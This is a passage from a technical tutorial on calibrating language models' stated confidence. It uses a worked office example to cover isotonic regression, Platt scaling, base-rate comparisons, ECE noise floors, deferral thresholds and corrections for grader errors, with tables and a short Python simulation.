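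Merging can raise the AUROC on the labelled set. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers above each cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression turns this curve into its convex hull, replacing any dents with straight lines. On the office's data, the AUROC rises from 0.635 to 0.647 because answers at 90 and 95 are now tied. Before merging, those at 95 ranked higher, although they were right less often. That reversal could easily be chance, so the office shouldn't expect the same gain on new answers.

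### Where the size of the number matters

In practice, the map is mainly useful for setting the cut-off. Suppose passing on a wrong answer costs the office 2.5 times as much as having a clerk check an answer. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, passing it on is cheaper when $2.5(1-q) < 1$, that is, when $q > 0.6$.

With the raw confidences, this rule lets through every answer stated at 70% or more. The clerk checks 4 answers and 22 wrong ones get through. Counting each of those as 2.5 checks, the total is 4 + 2.5 × 22 = 59 checks, barely fewer than the 60 needed to check every answer. With the isotonic map, the rule lets through only answers stated at 90% or more, and the total falls to 20 + 2.5 × 13 = 52.5 checks. The office could have used a 90% cut-off without the map, but it needed the graded answers to find out that this cut-off was the best.

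*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, on the labelled set, decisions based on the isotonic map never have a higher loss than decisions based on the raw scores, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. On new answers, a map fitted to a small labelled set can put the decision cut-off in the wrong place.

Corrected probabilities also help with planning. For the 40 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, the expected number of errors is 2.6 using the raw confidences and 13 using the isotonic map. A manager budgeting for complaints needs the figure of 13, even though the same 40 answers are selected with either score.

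### A score for answering or abstaining

The office can state its costs, but someone comparing models for general use cannot. Wu and colleagues therefore average over users with different attitudes to risk. A user with threshold $t$ gains 1 from a right answer, loses $t/(1-t)$ from a wrong one, and gets 0 if the model abstains. At $t = 0.6$ the loss is 1.5. The best policy for this user is to accept an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$, so a model with confidence $s$ answers every user whose threshold is $s$ or lower. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

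$$\text{right: } \int_0^s 1\,dt = s, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores −1.40. If the stated confidence is $s$ and the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = p$. The measure therefore rewards stating the true chance, as the Brier score and log loss do.

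Unlike the other two scores, the answer-or-abstain score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Suppose a model gets one answer right and one wrong. Its average log loss is 3.45 whether it states 99.9% for both or 0.1% for both. Its answer-or-abstain score is −2.45 if it states 99.9%, but just above zero if it states 0.1%, because it then almost always abstains.

A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where a wrong answer scores −8.21. With a cap of 99%, the same answer would score −3.62. The uncorrected scores of models that often state 100% therefore depend heavily on the cap.

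### How much of the gain is a corrected average

Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic maps for five models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested them on another 1,000. The ECE fell sharply, and the answer-or-abstain scores rose from far below zero to about zero.

The paper does not compare these results with a base-rate predictor, but its published accuracies make the comparison possible. At an overall accuracy of $p$, the base-rate predictor has an expected score of

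$$p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Llama 3.3 70B answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so its base-rate score is 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806, or 0.020. The last column of the table gives this score for each model.

| Model | ECE before → after | Score before | Score after | Base rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% → 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7% → 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
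| GPT-oss-120b | 64.2% → 6.0% | −0.66 | −0.000 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.6% → 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% → 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

For Llama, using the base rate alone would have produced 2.990 of the 2.994 points gained. The remaining 0.004 is smaller than the published margin of error, ±0.007. For Grok-3 Mini, the remainder is also smaller than the margin of error. For GPT-oss-120b and GPT-4o mini, the base rate appears to do better than the fitted map.

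Those last two comparisons are the least certain, because the calculation assumes that each model was as accurate on the test questions as in the main benchmark. GPT-oss-120b's uncorrected ECE was 58.5% in the main benchmark and 64.2% here, and GPT-4o mini's figures also differ. The other three models' figures match almost exactly.

If the confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, Llama would average 0.194, since each right answer would score 1 and each wrong one 0. The corrected confidence reached about an eighth of that. Anyone who acted on Llama's raw stated confidence would have accepted a great many wrong answers, and isotonic regression removed that serious danger. But the office could have got nearly all of this benefit by grading a sample, finding that about one answer in five was right, and ignoring the stated confidence.

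### Confidence stated before answering

Yang and colleagues tested isotonic regression with a different target, the share of correct answers among 100 sampled for each question. They asked three models, before answering each question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The Brier score in this test uses the share of correct answers in place of a correctness label, so the randomness of a single answer no longer adds to it.

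They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the same share from the model's internal activations as it processes the question. Running the probe takes less compute than generating one token, but it requires access to the model's internals. Both the probe and the isotonic map used large training sets, such as 7,473 questions for TriviaQA, so the results show how well a map can perform when labels are plentiful.

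The table gives Brier scores for five of the 21 combinations of model and question set. The last two columns give the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, where 1 means they have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model and questions | Raw | Isotonic | Probe | Rank correlation, raw → isotonic | Rank correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA | 0.2717 | 0.1840 | 0.1101 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.64 |
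| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.4093 | 0.1327 | 0.0578 | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 0.4673 | 0.0271 | 0.0306 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.1204 | 0.0813 | 0.1027 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH | 0.0186 | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.54 |

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score in 20 of the 21 combinations, while the rank correlations mostly stayed about the same. In the extreme case, Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, yet the Brier score fell by 94% because the model got only 3.1% of the answers right and the map learned to give low probabilities.

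The base-rate comparison is possible here too. If the accuracies on individual questions have mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a random guess between 0 and 1 has an expected Brier score of $\tfrac13 - \bar\mu + \bar\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, and always guessing the mean scores $\sigma^2$. Yang and colleagues publish the random-guess score and the mean, which imply a base-rate score of about 0.19 for Olmo-3 on TriviaQA. This estimate is rough because the published random-guess scores seem to come from a simulation, but it suggests that most of Olmo-3's improvement from 0.272 to 0.184 again came from correcting its average confidence. The probe scored 0.110, so the model's activations contained much more information about which questions it could answer than its stated confidence did.

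For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the same calculation gives a base-rate score of about 0.16. The model's raw confidence already scored better than that, and the map improved it further. Its corrected confidence also scored better than the probe on six of the seven question sets and tied on the other, so access to a model's internals is not always an advantage. For Olmo-3, however, the probe was better on all seven sets.

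The exception among the 21 was gpt-oss-20b on MATH, where the Brier score rose from 0.0186 to 0.0216 and the ECE from 0.005 to 0.026. The raw confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, so there was little to correct. Noise in the fit is an unlikely cause, because the map was fitted on 12,000 questions. More probably, the training problems differed slightly from the 500 test problems, so a map fitted to the first set was slightly wrong for the second.

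A well-calibrated probability describes a group of questions, so it cannot by itself predict how much repeated attempts at each question will help. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 94% for $p = 0.5$ and $k = 4$. But in a group with a corrected probability of 0.5, the model may always get half of the questions right and always get the other half wrong. Four attempts at each question would then solve only half of them.

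### Better ranking needs more information

A second model can supply information that the stated confidence lacks. Hayes and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to estimate, from a question and an answer, the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven language models and compared it with corrections of those models' own stated confidence.

| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
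|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Isotonic regression had clearly the lowest ECE, but its Brier score was only 0.018 better than that of always predicting the base rate. Slightly more than half of the answers were right, so this baseline would have scored about 0.249. Pinocchio's Brier score was 0.085 better than the baseline, despite its larger calibration error.

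Part of Pinocchio's advantage could have come from recognizing hard questions. To test this, Hayes and colleagues looked at 397 questions that some of the models answered correctly and others did not. A score based only on the question would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question. Pinocchio averaged 0.726, so it also used the content of the answers.

Pinocchio could accept 27% to 35% of the answers without human review, depending on the model, at an accuracy of 90%, so people would still have to check most of them. To bring the accuracy of all answers to 95%, reviewers who started with the lowest scores had to check 79% of them. Reviewers working in random order should have to check about 90%, because about half the answers were wrong, so starting with the lowest scores saves about 11 percentage points. Hayes and colleagues report a saving of 21 points because they put the random-order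 figure at 100%.

### Deferral under an error limit

Instead of using a ratio of costs, an office may prefer to set a fixed limit, such as a rule that at most 20% of the answers it passes on may be wrong. Among the cut-offs that meet the limit, the lowest passes on the most answers. If no cut-off meets it, every answer goes to a clerk.

In the office's data, only the cut-off at 100 meets a 20% limit, with one wrong answer out of eight. The true error rate could be much higher. Shen uses a one-sided upper limit like the one calculated earlier for eight right answers in a row, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit. With $k$ errors among $n$ answers, it is the error rate $R$ that solves

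$$P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k\bigr) = \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent answers and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the limit. For one error in eight and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 47%. The other five cut-offs have limits between 47% and 51%, so 60 labels cannot guarantee even a 40% error rate.

Trying several cut-offs weakens the guarantee. If each of six cut-offs has a 5% chance of passing when it should fail, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can be as high as 30%. Shen therefore divides $\delta$ by the number of cut-offs. The guarantee then holds for whichever cut-off the office picks, as long as new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

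This makes the test very strict for a labelled set of 200. With 20 cut-offs, each one has to pass at $\delta = 0.0025$. Even a rule that accepts all 200 answers can then pass with at most 24 errors (12%) under a 20% limit, and at most 8 (4%) under a 10% limit.

Only three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task passed at 20%, and none passed at 10%. The table shows how those three did on the test questions.

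| Model and questions | Error rate without deferral | Answers passed on | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two cases, the model was already accurate enough and deferral made little difference. In the third, deferral reduced an unacceptable error rate to an acceptable one, but a person would have had to check 56.4% of the answers. About 27% of those were wrong, not much more than the 21.5% expected in a random selection.

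Shen gives two examples from the third case, where the threshold on the corrected scale was 0.702. Platt scaling turned a stated 100% into 0.94, so the system passed on the answer, which was right. It turned a stated 90% on a legal question about domestic violence into 0.696, so the system deferred the answer, which was wrong, to a person. The threshold was equivalent to deferring every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or below.

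A model that is accurate enough can still fail. Gemma3-12B failed at the 20% limit, although it got only 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong. A model with that error rate would make more than 24 errors on 200 questions about a quarter of the time, so Gemma3-12B may have failed by chance.

### Keeping the guarantee with isotonic regression

Shen's guarantee requires the list of cut-offs to be fixed before anyone looks at the grades. Platt scaling meets this condition because it keeps every stated level as a possible cut-off. Isotonic regression doesn't meet it, because it uses the grades to decide which levels to merge.

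The office's map has four blocks, but dividing 5% by four and testing each cut-off at 1.25% does not guarantee the promised 5% limit. Isotonic regression used the grades to pick those four cut-offs from the original six, which favoured cut-offs above which the answers happened to do well. The total risk can therefore reach six times 1.25%, or 7.5%. With Shen's averages of 20.2 levels and 5.3 blocks, the same division could raise the risk to about 19%.

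Shen recommends certifying thresholds only with Platt scaling. That is stricter than necessary, because every cut-off between isotonic blocks is also a cut-off between stated levels. If the office divides by six, the number of original levels, instead of four, the number of blocks, the guarantee covers the isotonic cut-offs too.

A separate labelled split also restores the guarantee, and it lets the office test fewer cut-offs. The office fits the map on one set of graded answers, freezes the blocks, and counts errors on a second set. Dividing by four is now correct because the second set's grades weren't used to form the blocks. If the office uses the first set to choose a single cut-off, it doesn't need to divide.

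Suppose the first 60 answers lead the office to test the cut-off at 100. It then grades only new answers stated at 100%. If one in eight is wrong, 40 new answers with 5 errors give an upper limit on the error rate of about 25%, still too high. With 88 answers and 11 errors, the limit falls just below 20%. The office has to fix the number of answers in advance, because grading until the limit drops far enough would again let the grades determine the outcome. At the rate seen so far, the model would have to answer about 660 questions to produce 88 answers stated at 100%, and the resulting rule would spare the clerk only 13% of the checks.

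## Checking the fitted map

On the 60 answers used for the fit, the office's map has an ECE of exactly zero. It gives 0.875 to eight answers, for instance, because seven of those eight were right. If someone shuffled the 60 grades and fitted a new map, its ECE would also be zero, even though stated confidence would then be unrelated to correctness.

Khan and Misri show that such a result is weak evidence. They fitted four maps to each group of questions and measured the average ECE both on the items used for the fit and on held-out items.

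| Map | Same items | Left-out items, one division | Left-out items, mean of ten divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

Averaged over ten splits, the two maps that scored perfectly on their own data did no better than temperature scaling on held-out items. A single split is a poor guide. Bad luck is unlikely to explain isotonic regression's result of 0.108, which is far from its ten-split mean given a standard deviation of only 0.007.

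### Scoring answers the map has not seen

The cleanest check is to fit on some answers and test on others, but this takes more labelled answers than a small office may have. If the office fitted on 40 of its 60 answers and tested on 20, the Brier score's improvement over raw stated confidence would have a standard error of about 0.06. The improvement is only 0.077, even on the answers used for fitting. The office would need about 50 test answers for that improvement to equal two standard errors, and about 150 for the smaller gain of 0.019 over the base-rate predictor.

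Cross-fitting uses every answer for both fitting and checking. The office divides its 60 answers into five folds, fits a map on four, and applies it to the fifth, repeating until each fold has been left out once. Each answer then has a probability from a map fitted without its grade. Repeats of the same question must stay in the same fold. Cross-fitting checks the fitting procedure, so the office still fits the final map on all 60 answers.

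With only 60 answers, each fold can be a single answer. Answers with the same stated confidence and the same grade are interchangeable, so 12 fits are enough. If the office leaves out the one wrong answer stated at 100%, the other seven at that level are all correct, so the map gives that level a probability of 1 and the left-out answer gets the worst possible score.

| Forecast | Brier score, same 60 answers | Brier score, each answer left out | Log loss, each answer left out |
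|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.298 | 0.298 | infinite |
| Base-rate predictor | 0.240 | 0.248 | 0.690 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.221 | 0.253 | infinite |
| Isotonic regression with pseudo-counts | 0.222 | 0.249 | 0.695 |
| Platt scaling | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.676 |

The isotonic map scored best on the answers used for fitting, but on the held-out answers it does slightly worse than predicting the base rate for every answer, which ignores the stated confidence. Platt scaling does slightly better than the base rate. Neither difference means much, since each has a standard error of almost 0.02.

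The office should not compute an AUROC from these left-out probabilities. Leaving out a right answer lowers the base rate to 35/59, or 0.593, and leaving out a wrong one raises it to 36/59, or 0.610. A forecast that only gives this base rate therefore scores every wrong answer above every right one, and its AUROC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from an uninformative forecast. The raw stated confidence needs no fitting, so its AUROC avoids the problem.

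### Refitting the map on resampled answers

The bootstrap shows how much the map would change if the office had graded different answers. The office resamples its answers and refits the map, as for the smoothed fit described earlier, but records the map's value at each confidence level instead of averaging the maps. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the values at each level form an interval. A typical round leaves out about 22 of the 60 answers, which can be used to test that round's map.

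The office must refit the map in every round of resampling. Khan and Misri resampled their items only after cross-fitting, and they warn that their intervals leave out the variation in the maps themselves. To compare two maps, the office should fit and score both on the same resamples, because an unusually hard set of answers affects both. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses 1,000 such paired resamples.

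The bootstrap is unreliable at confidence levels with few errors. The single wrong answer at 100% is absent from 36% of the resamples, and in all of those the map gives that level a probability of exactly 1. If all eight answers at that level had been right, every resample containing the level would give 1, and the interval would have zero width. The binomial intervals used earlier are better for such levels.

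### The error a perfect map would show

Suppose the office now grades 120 new answers, with the same mix of confidence levels, and applies the map fitted on the first 60.

| Stated confidence | Right / total | Accuracy | 95% interval | Isotonic map | Platt map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 / 8 | 0.375 | 0.09–0.76 | 0.400 | 0.36 |
| 70 | 4 / 12 | 0.333 | 0.10–0.65 | 0.400 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 11 / 20 | 0.550 | 0.32–0.77 | 0.500 | 0.51 |
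| 90 | 25 / 40 | 0.625 | 0.46–0.77 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 95 | 16 / 24 | 0.667 | 0.45–0.84 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 12 / 16 | 0.750 | 0.48–0.93 | 0.875 | 0.82 |

With one bin for each of the isotonic map's four values, the ECE is 0.042. Even a flawless map would usually have a larger ECE, so this value is not evidence of a fault in the map.

The reason is that ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a level has true accuracy $p$ and the map gives it exactly $p$, the expected gap on $n$ test answers is about

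$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

A perfectly calibrated map that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 would still have an average measured calibration error of 0.055 on 50 test answers. With 500 answers, this would fall to 0.017, and no finite number would bring it to zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it is largest for the best-calibrated maps. The bias can also reverse a comparison. *T-Cal* (2022) constructs a miscalibrated predictor that gets a lower average error than a perfectly calibrated one unless the measure is corrected for bias.

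A short simulation gives this noise floor for any test set. It repeatedly draws new grades from the map's probabilities, as if they were exactly right, and computes the ECE for each draw.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
p = np.repeat([0.4, 0.5, 0.625, 0.875], [20, 20, 64, 16])

def ece(p, y):   # one bin for each value the map gives
    return sum(abs((p[p == v] - y[p == v]).sum()) for v in np.unique(p)) / len(p)

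floor = [ece(p, rng.random(len(p)) < p) for _ in range(10000)]
np.mean(floor), np.quantile(floor, 0.95)   # about 0.063 and 0.11
```

A perfect map would therefore have an average ECE of 0.063 on these 120 answers, so the office's 0.042 doesn't indicate a fault, but it doesn't prove the map is calibrated. The interval for answers stated at 100% still runs from 0.48 to 0.93. The raw stated confidence has an ECE of 0.268, far more than chance would produce.

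The same floor applies to published results. On Shen's 617 TruthfulQA questions, a perfect map with five equally common values and an accuracy near one half would have an average ECE of about 0.036. Shen reports the same ECE for Llama3.2-3B after both Platt scaling and isotonic regression, so there may be no calibration error left to remove.

### Bins and ways around them

When a model uses a few confidence scores repeatedly, moving a bin edge past one of them puts a large share of the answers in a different bin. Dai and Wang measured GPT-5.2's ECE on the same MMLU answers with different bins. Ten bins of equal width gave 0.082, fifteen gave 0.095 and twenty gave 0.102. The rise from ten to twenty is 24%, although their text puts it at about 13%. Ten bins with roughly equal numbers of answers gave only 0.051. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for two fifths of the answers, so the software has to either split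 identical scores arbitrarily or accept uneven bins. With confidence stated on a 0–20 scale, the ECEs from the two kinds of bin differed by only 0.006.

Binning hides calibration error only when a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident predictions. For example, if a model is overconfident at 95 and underconfident at 90, the two errors partly cancel in a bin that holds both. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error and is usually lower. For an image classifier corrected with Platt scaling, they estimated an error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins, but found with finer bins that it was at least twice that.

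The office uses six stated levels, which give at most six corrected values, even with Platt scaling. It can therefore avoid the problem of choosing bins by giving each value its own bin, but the noise will remain.

Kumar and colleagues reduce the noise with a correction that originated in weather forecasting. Chance adds about $a(1-a)/n$ to the squared gap at a level with $n$ answers and measured accuracy $a$, so they subtract an estimate of it:

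$$\sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\left[(s-a_s)^2-\frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s-1}\right].$$

Here $s$ runs over the distinct values, $n_s$ is the number of answers at each, and $a_s$ is their accuracy. For the raw stated confidence on the first 60 answers, the uncorrected sum of squared error is 0.078. The correction removes 0.025 of this as noise, nearly a third, and leaves 0.053. The result can be negative, which means the gaps are smaller than chance would produce on average. The formula fails for a value with only one answer, so the office would have to merge such a value with a neighbouring one.

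Other measures try to choose the bins automatically or avoid them:

- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from bin to bin. This relies on the same assumption as isotonic regression.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) adds a smoothed ECE, which averages over neighbouring scores so that no answer can jump across a bin edge. With only six levels there is little to smooth, and the result depends on treating 95 and 100 as near neighbours.
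- Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, fit a second isotonic regression to the test answers and use its blocks as bins. They call the method CORP.

CORP suits the office best because it needs no settings and works with very few answers. It also avoids the instability of binning, which Dimitriadis and colleagues show on 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where using nine, ten or eleven bins gave drastically different reliability diagrams. On the office's 120 new answers, the accuracies at the map's four values are 0.350, 0.550, 0.641 and 0.750. These already rise from each value to the next, so the second isotonic fit leaves them unchanged. Replacing the map's values with these accuracies lowers the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.227, a difference of 0.003, which is the miscalibration.

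This figure can't be negative, so it has a noise floor as well. Dimitriadis and colleagues show the floor on the diagram as a band around the diagonal that contains 90% of the curves they simulate assuming the forecasts are calibrated. Like any other measure, CORP needs separate test answers, because a second isotonic regression on the 60 answers used for the fit would return the first one unchanged and give a miscalibration of exactly zero.

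### What to report

The table by confidence level is the most useful part of a report, because it shows where the map is based on few answers. The office should put the scores for the map, the raw stated confidence and the base-rate predictor below it, all computed on the same test answers. These are the scores for the 120 new answers. The base-rate predictor uses 0.60, the accuracy on the first 60 answers. Log loss for the stated confidence treats 100% as 99%.

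| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.301 | 0.950 | 0.630 |
| Base-rate predictor | 0.008 | 0.242 | 0.676 | 0.500 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.042 | 0.230 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| Platt scaling | 0.039 | 0.229 | 0.651 | 0.630 |

The isotonic map improves on the stated confidence by 0.071 in Brier score, with a standard error of 0.024, which is convincing. Its gain over the base-rate predictor is 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012, which is too uncertain to rely on. If the true gain is 0.012, the office would need about 470 test answers for it to reach two standard errors. For now, the office can say that the correction works, but not that the model's confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. Merging confidence levels raised the AUROC on the answers used to fit the map, but on the test answers the map's AUROC is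 slightly below that of the stated confidence.

A low ECE is easy to misread without a base-rate comparison, which Alves and Vermeersch (2026) include in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They asked a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to state its confidence in 10,705 answers. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest of the eight methods they compared, but its Brier score was 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.16 from always predicting the base rate. Their own method, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, had an ECE of 0.22 but separated right answers from wrong ones far better than any other method.

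*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a similar reversal. On 842 questions, corrected verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.033 and a Brier score of 0.171. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.068, but a better Brier score, 0.147, so choosing by ECE would have meant picking the worse forecast.

ECE shows only the size of the calibration error, so it also helps to report average confidence minus accuracy with its sign, as *ConfidenceBench* does. For the raw stated confidence on the new answers, this gap is +0.268. It equals the ECE, so the model was overconfident at every level.

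### Errors that cancel between groups

A map can be accurate overall and still be wrong for particular kinds of question. Suppose the office has 100 new answers with a corrected probability of 0.60, and 60 are right, so the map passes the check. If 50 of them concern what a policy covers and 40 of those are right, while the other 50 concern amounts and 20 of those are right, the map is 20 points too low for coverage questions and 20 points too high for questions about amounts. A clerk who handles only claims for amounts would regularly trust the answers too much.

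The opposite errors of the classifier Laya, described earlier, cancel in this way. Its ECE was 0.073 over all 1,065 items but averaged 0.143 within groups. Khan and Misri simulated the noise floor for each group to see which errors were larger than chance alone would produce.

| Group | Items | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | ECE that a perfect map exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
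| Three to five options | 681 | −0.054 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Eleven or more options | 270 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Rating questions | 89 | +0.083 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 25 | −0.117 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The 0.143 figure somewhat overstates the hidden error, because it gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 questions in the largest group. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.107. Errors in opposite directions therefore account for the rise from 0.073 to 0.107, and the further rise to 0.143 comes from two small groups whose errors could be due to chance. The damaging error is the one in the group with eleven or more options, which is real however the results are interpreted.

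Opposite errors can also cancel out within a group. Among the questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese text and overconfident by 15 on Arabic. But if the office checks 20 groups, about one should exceed its 5% limit by chance, even if the map is perfect. The office should therefore choose two or three groupings before it looks at the results, such as question type and language, and treat any other pattern as a hypothesis to test on new answers.

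A large group can also dominate the pooled AUROC. In Alves and Vermeersch's data, 98.5% of the answers came from SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers. Their classifier had an AUROC of about 0.88 overall, but only 0.62 (interval 0.53 to 0.70) on the 164 TruthfulQA answers.

### When the grades are wrong

All these checks treat the grades as correct. Let $\theta$ be a model's true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the grader marks right, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the accuracy the office will observe is

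$$q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

If the true accuracy is 0.90 and the grader is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the expected share of answers graded correct is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The fitted map therefore gives 0.86 instead of 0.90, and it appears calibrated on a test set marked by the same grader. Cross-fitting cannot reveal the mistake, because the same grading errors affect the labels used for fitting and testing.

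A grader that misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones pulls the measured accuracy at every confidence level towards one half. A true accuracy of 0.20 would appear as 0.23, so the map comes out flatter than it should. Graders that make one kind of mistake more often shift the whole map. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A true accuracy of 0.50 would then appear as 0.60, and the grader would overstate any accuracy below 0.75.

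If the office knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true accuracy, a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Because this correction is a rising straight line, the office can apply it to the finished isotonic map and get the same result as correcting each level before the fit. With a 95% accurate grader, the map's 0.400 becomes 0.389 and its 0.875 becomes 0.917. The office has to set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

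The correction assumes that the grader errs equally often at every confidence level. This is doubtful when the grader is a model, because a persuasive wrong answer may mislead it. Suppose it catches 95% of wrong answers in general but only 70% of those stated with 100% confidence. If the true accuracy at that level is 0.75, the office will observe 0.79, and the standard correction will change this to 0.82, which is further from the true value. The grader should at least not see the stated confidence.

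A weak grader also makes the correction fragile, because dividing by $q_0+q_1-1$ magnifies any error in the observed accuracy. The error grows by a factor of about 1.1 when that number is 0.9 and about 3.3 when it is 0.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one model's error rates for another can introduce severe bias when the grader treats the two models' answers differently. The office therefore needs to measure the grader's error rates on its own model's answers.

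That requires a person to regrade some answers by hand. A random sample is inefficient if most answers are right: among 100 answers from a model with 90% accuracy, only about ten are wrong. Even if the grader caught all ten, the 95% interval for its success rate on wrong answers would start at 69%. It is better to sample separately from the answers marked right and the answers marked wrong. If people confirm a share $u$ of the first and overturn a share $v$ of the second, the true accuracy is

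$$u \times \text{share marked right} + v \times \text{share marked wrong}.$$

In the example with 0.86, people would confirm 99.4% of the answers the grader marked right and overturn 32% of those it marked wrong, even though the grader is right 95% of the time. Most of the checking should go to the answers marked wrong, but the office also has to check some of those marked right, because otherwise its corrections could only raise the measured accuracy.

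Audits also show where a grader fails. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* describes a hand check of 200 grades, about 50 from each of four automatic graders. People agreed with 97.5% of the grades overall, but with only 90% of those from the symbolic mathematics grader, which made all five mistakes by rejecting correct answers because of their formatting. A map fitted to that grader's grades would make the model look less accurate at mathematics than it is.

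Checking the labels with a second model costs less than having a person check them, but it is a weaker check. One model wrote and labelled Khan and Misri's items, and another disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 labels. Removing the disputed items lowered the average ECE over groups only from 0.143 to 0.138, so the result does not depend on those labels. Only a person with the policy documents could tell the office whether the two models agree on some wrong labels.

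## Using the map on new questions, prompts and models

Even with correct grades, these checks cover only one period's questions, one prompt and one version of the model. The office will want to go on using the map after some of these have changed. It can do so as long as answers at each stated confidence are right as often as before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y=1 \mid c) = P_{\text{old}}(y=1 \mid c) \quad\text{for every } c.$$

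The mix of confidence levels can change without making the map wrong. For example, if the share of answers stated at 100% doubles and the same fraction of them is right, the map's value for 100% is still correct. Merged levels are a partial exception, because their shared value depends on how often each level occurs.

### What changes accuracy at a confidence level

**Harder questions.** Models barely lower their stated confidence on hard questions, so accuracy at each level falls.

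**Another prompt or scale.** Scores from two prompt formats had a correlation of only 0.126 in the earlier result, which suggests that a map fitted on one format would work badly on the other. Rewording a prompt can also leave more replies without a usable number. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked language models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct. The share of replies without a usable number ranged from 1.8% to 10.7% across three wordings with the same meaning.

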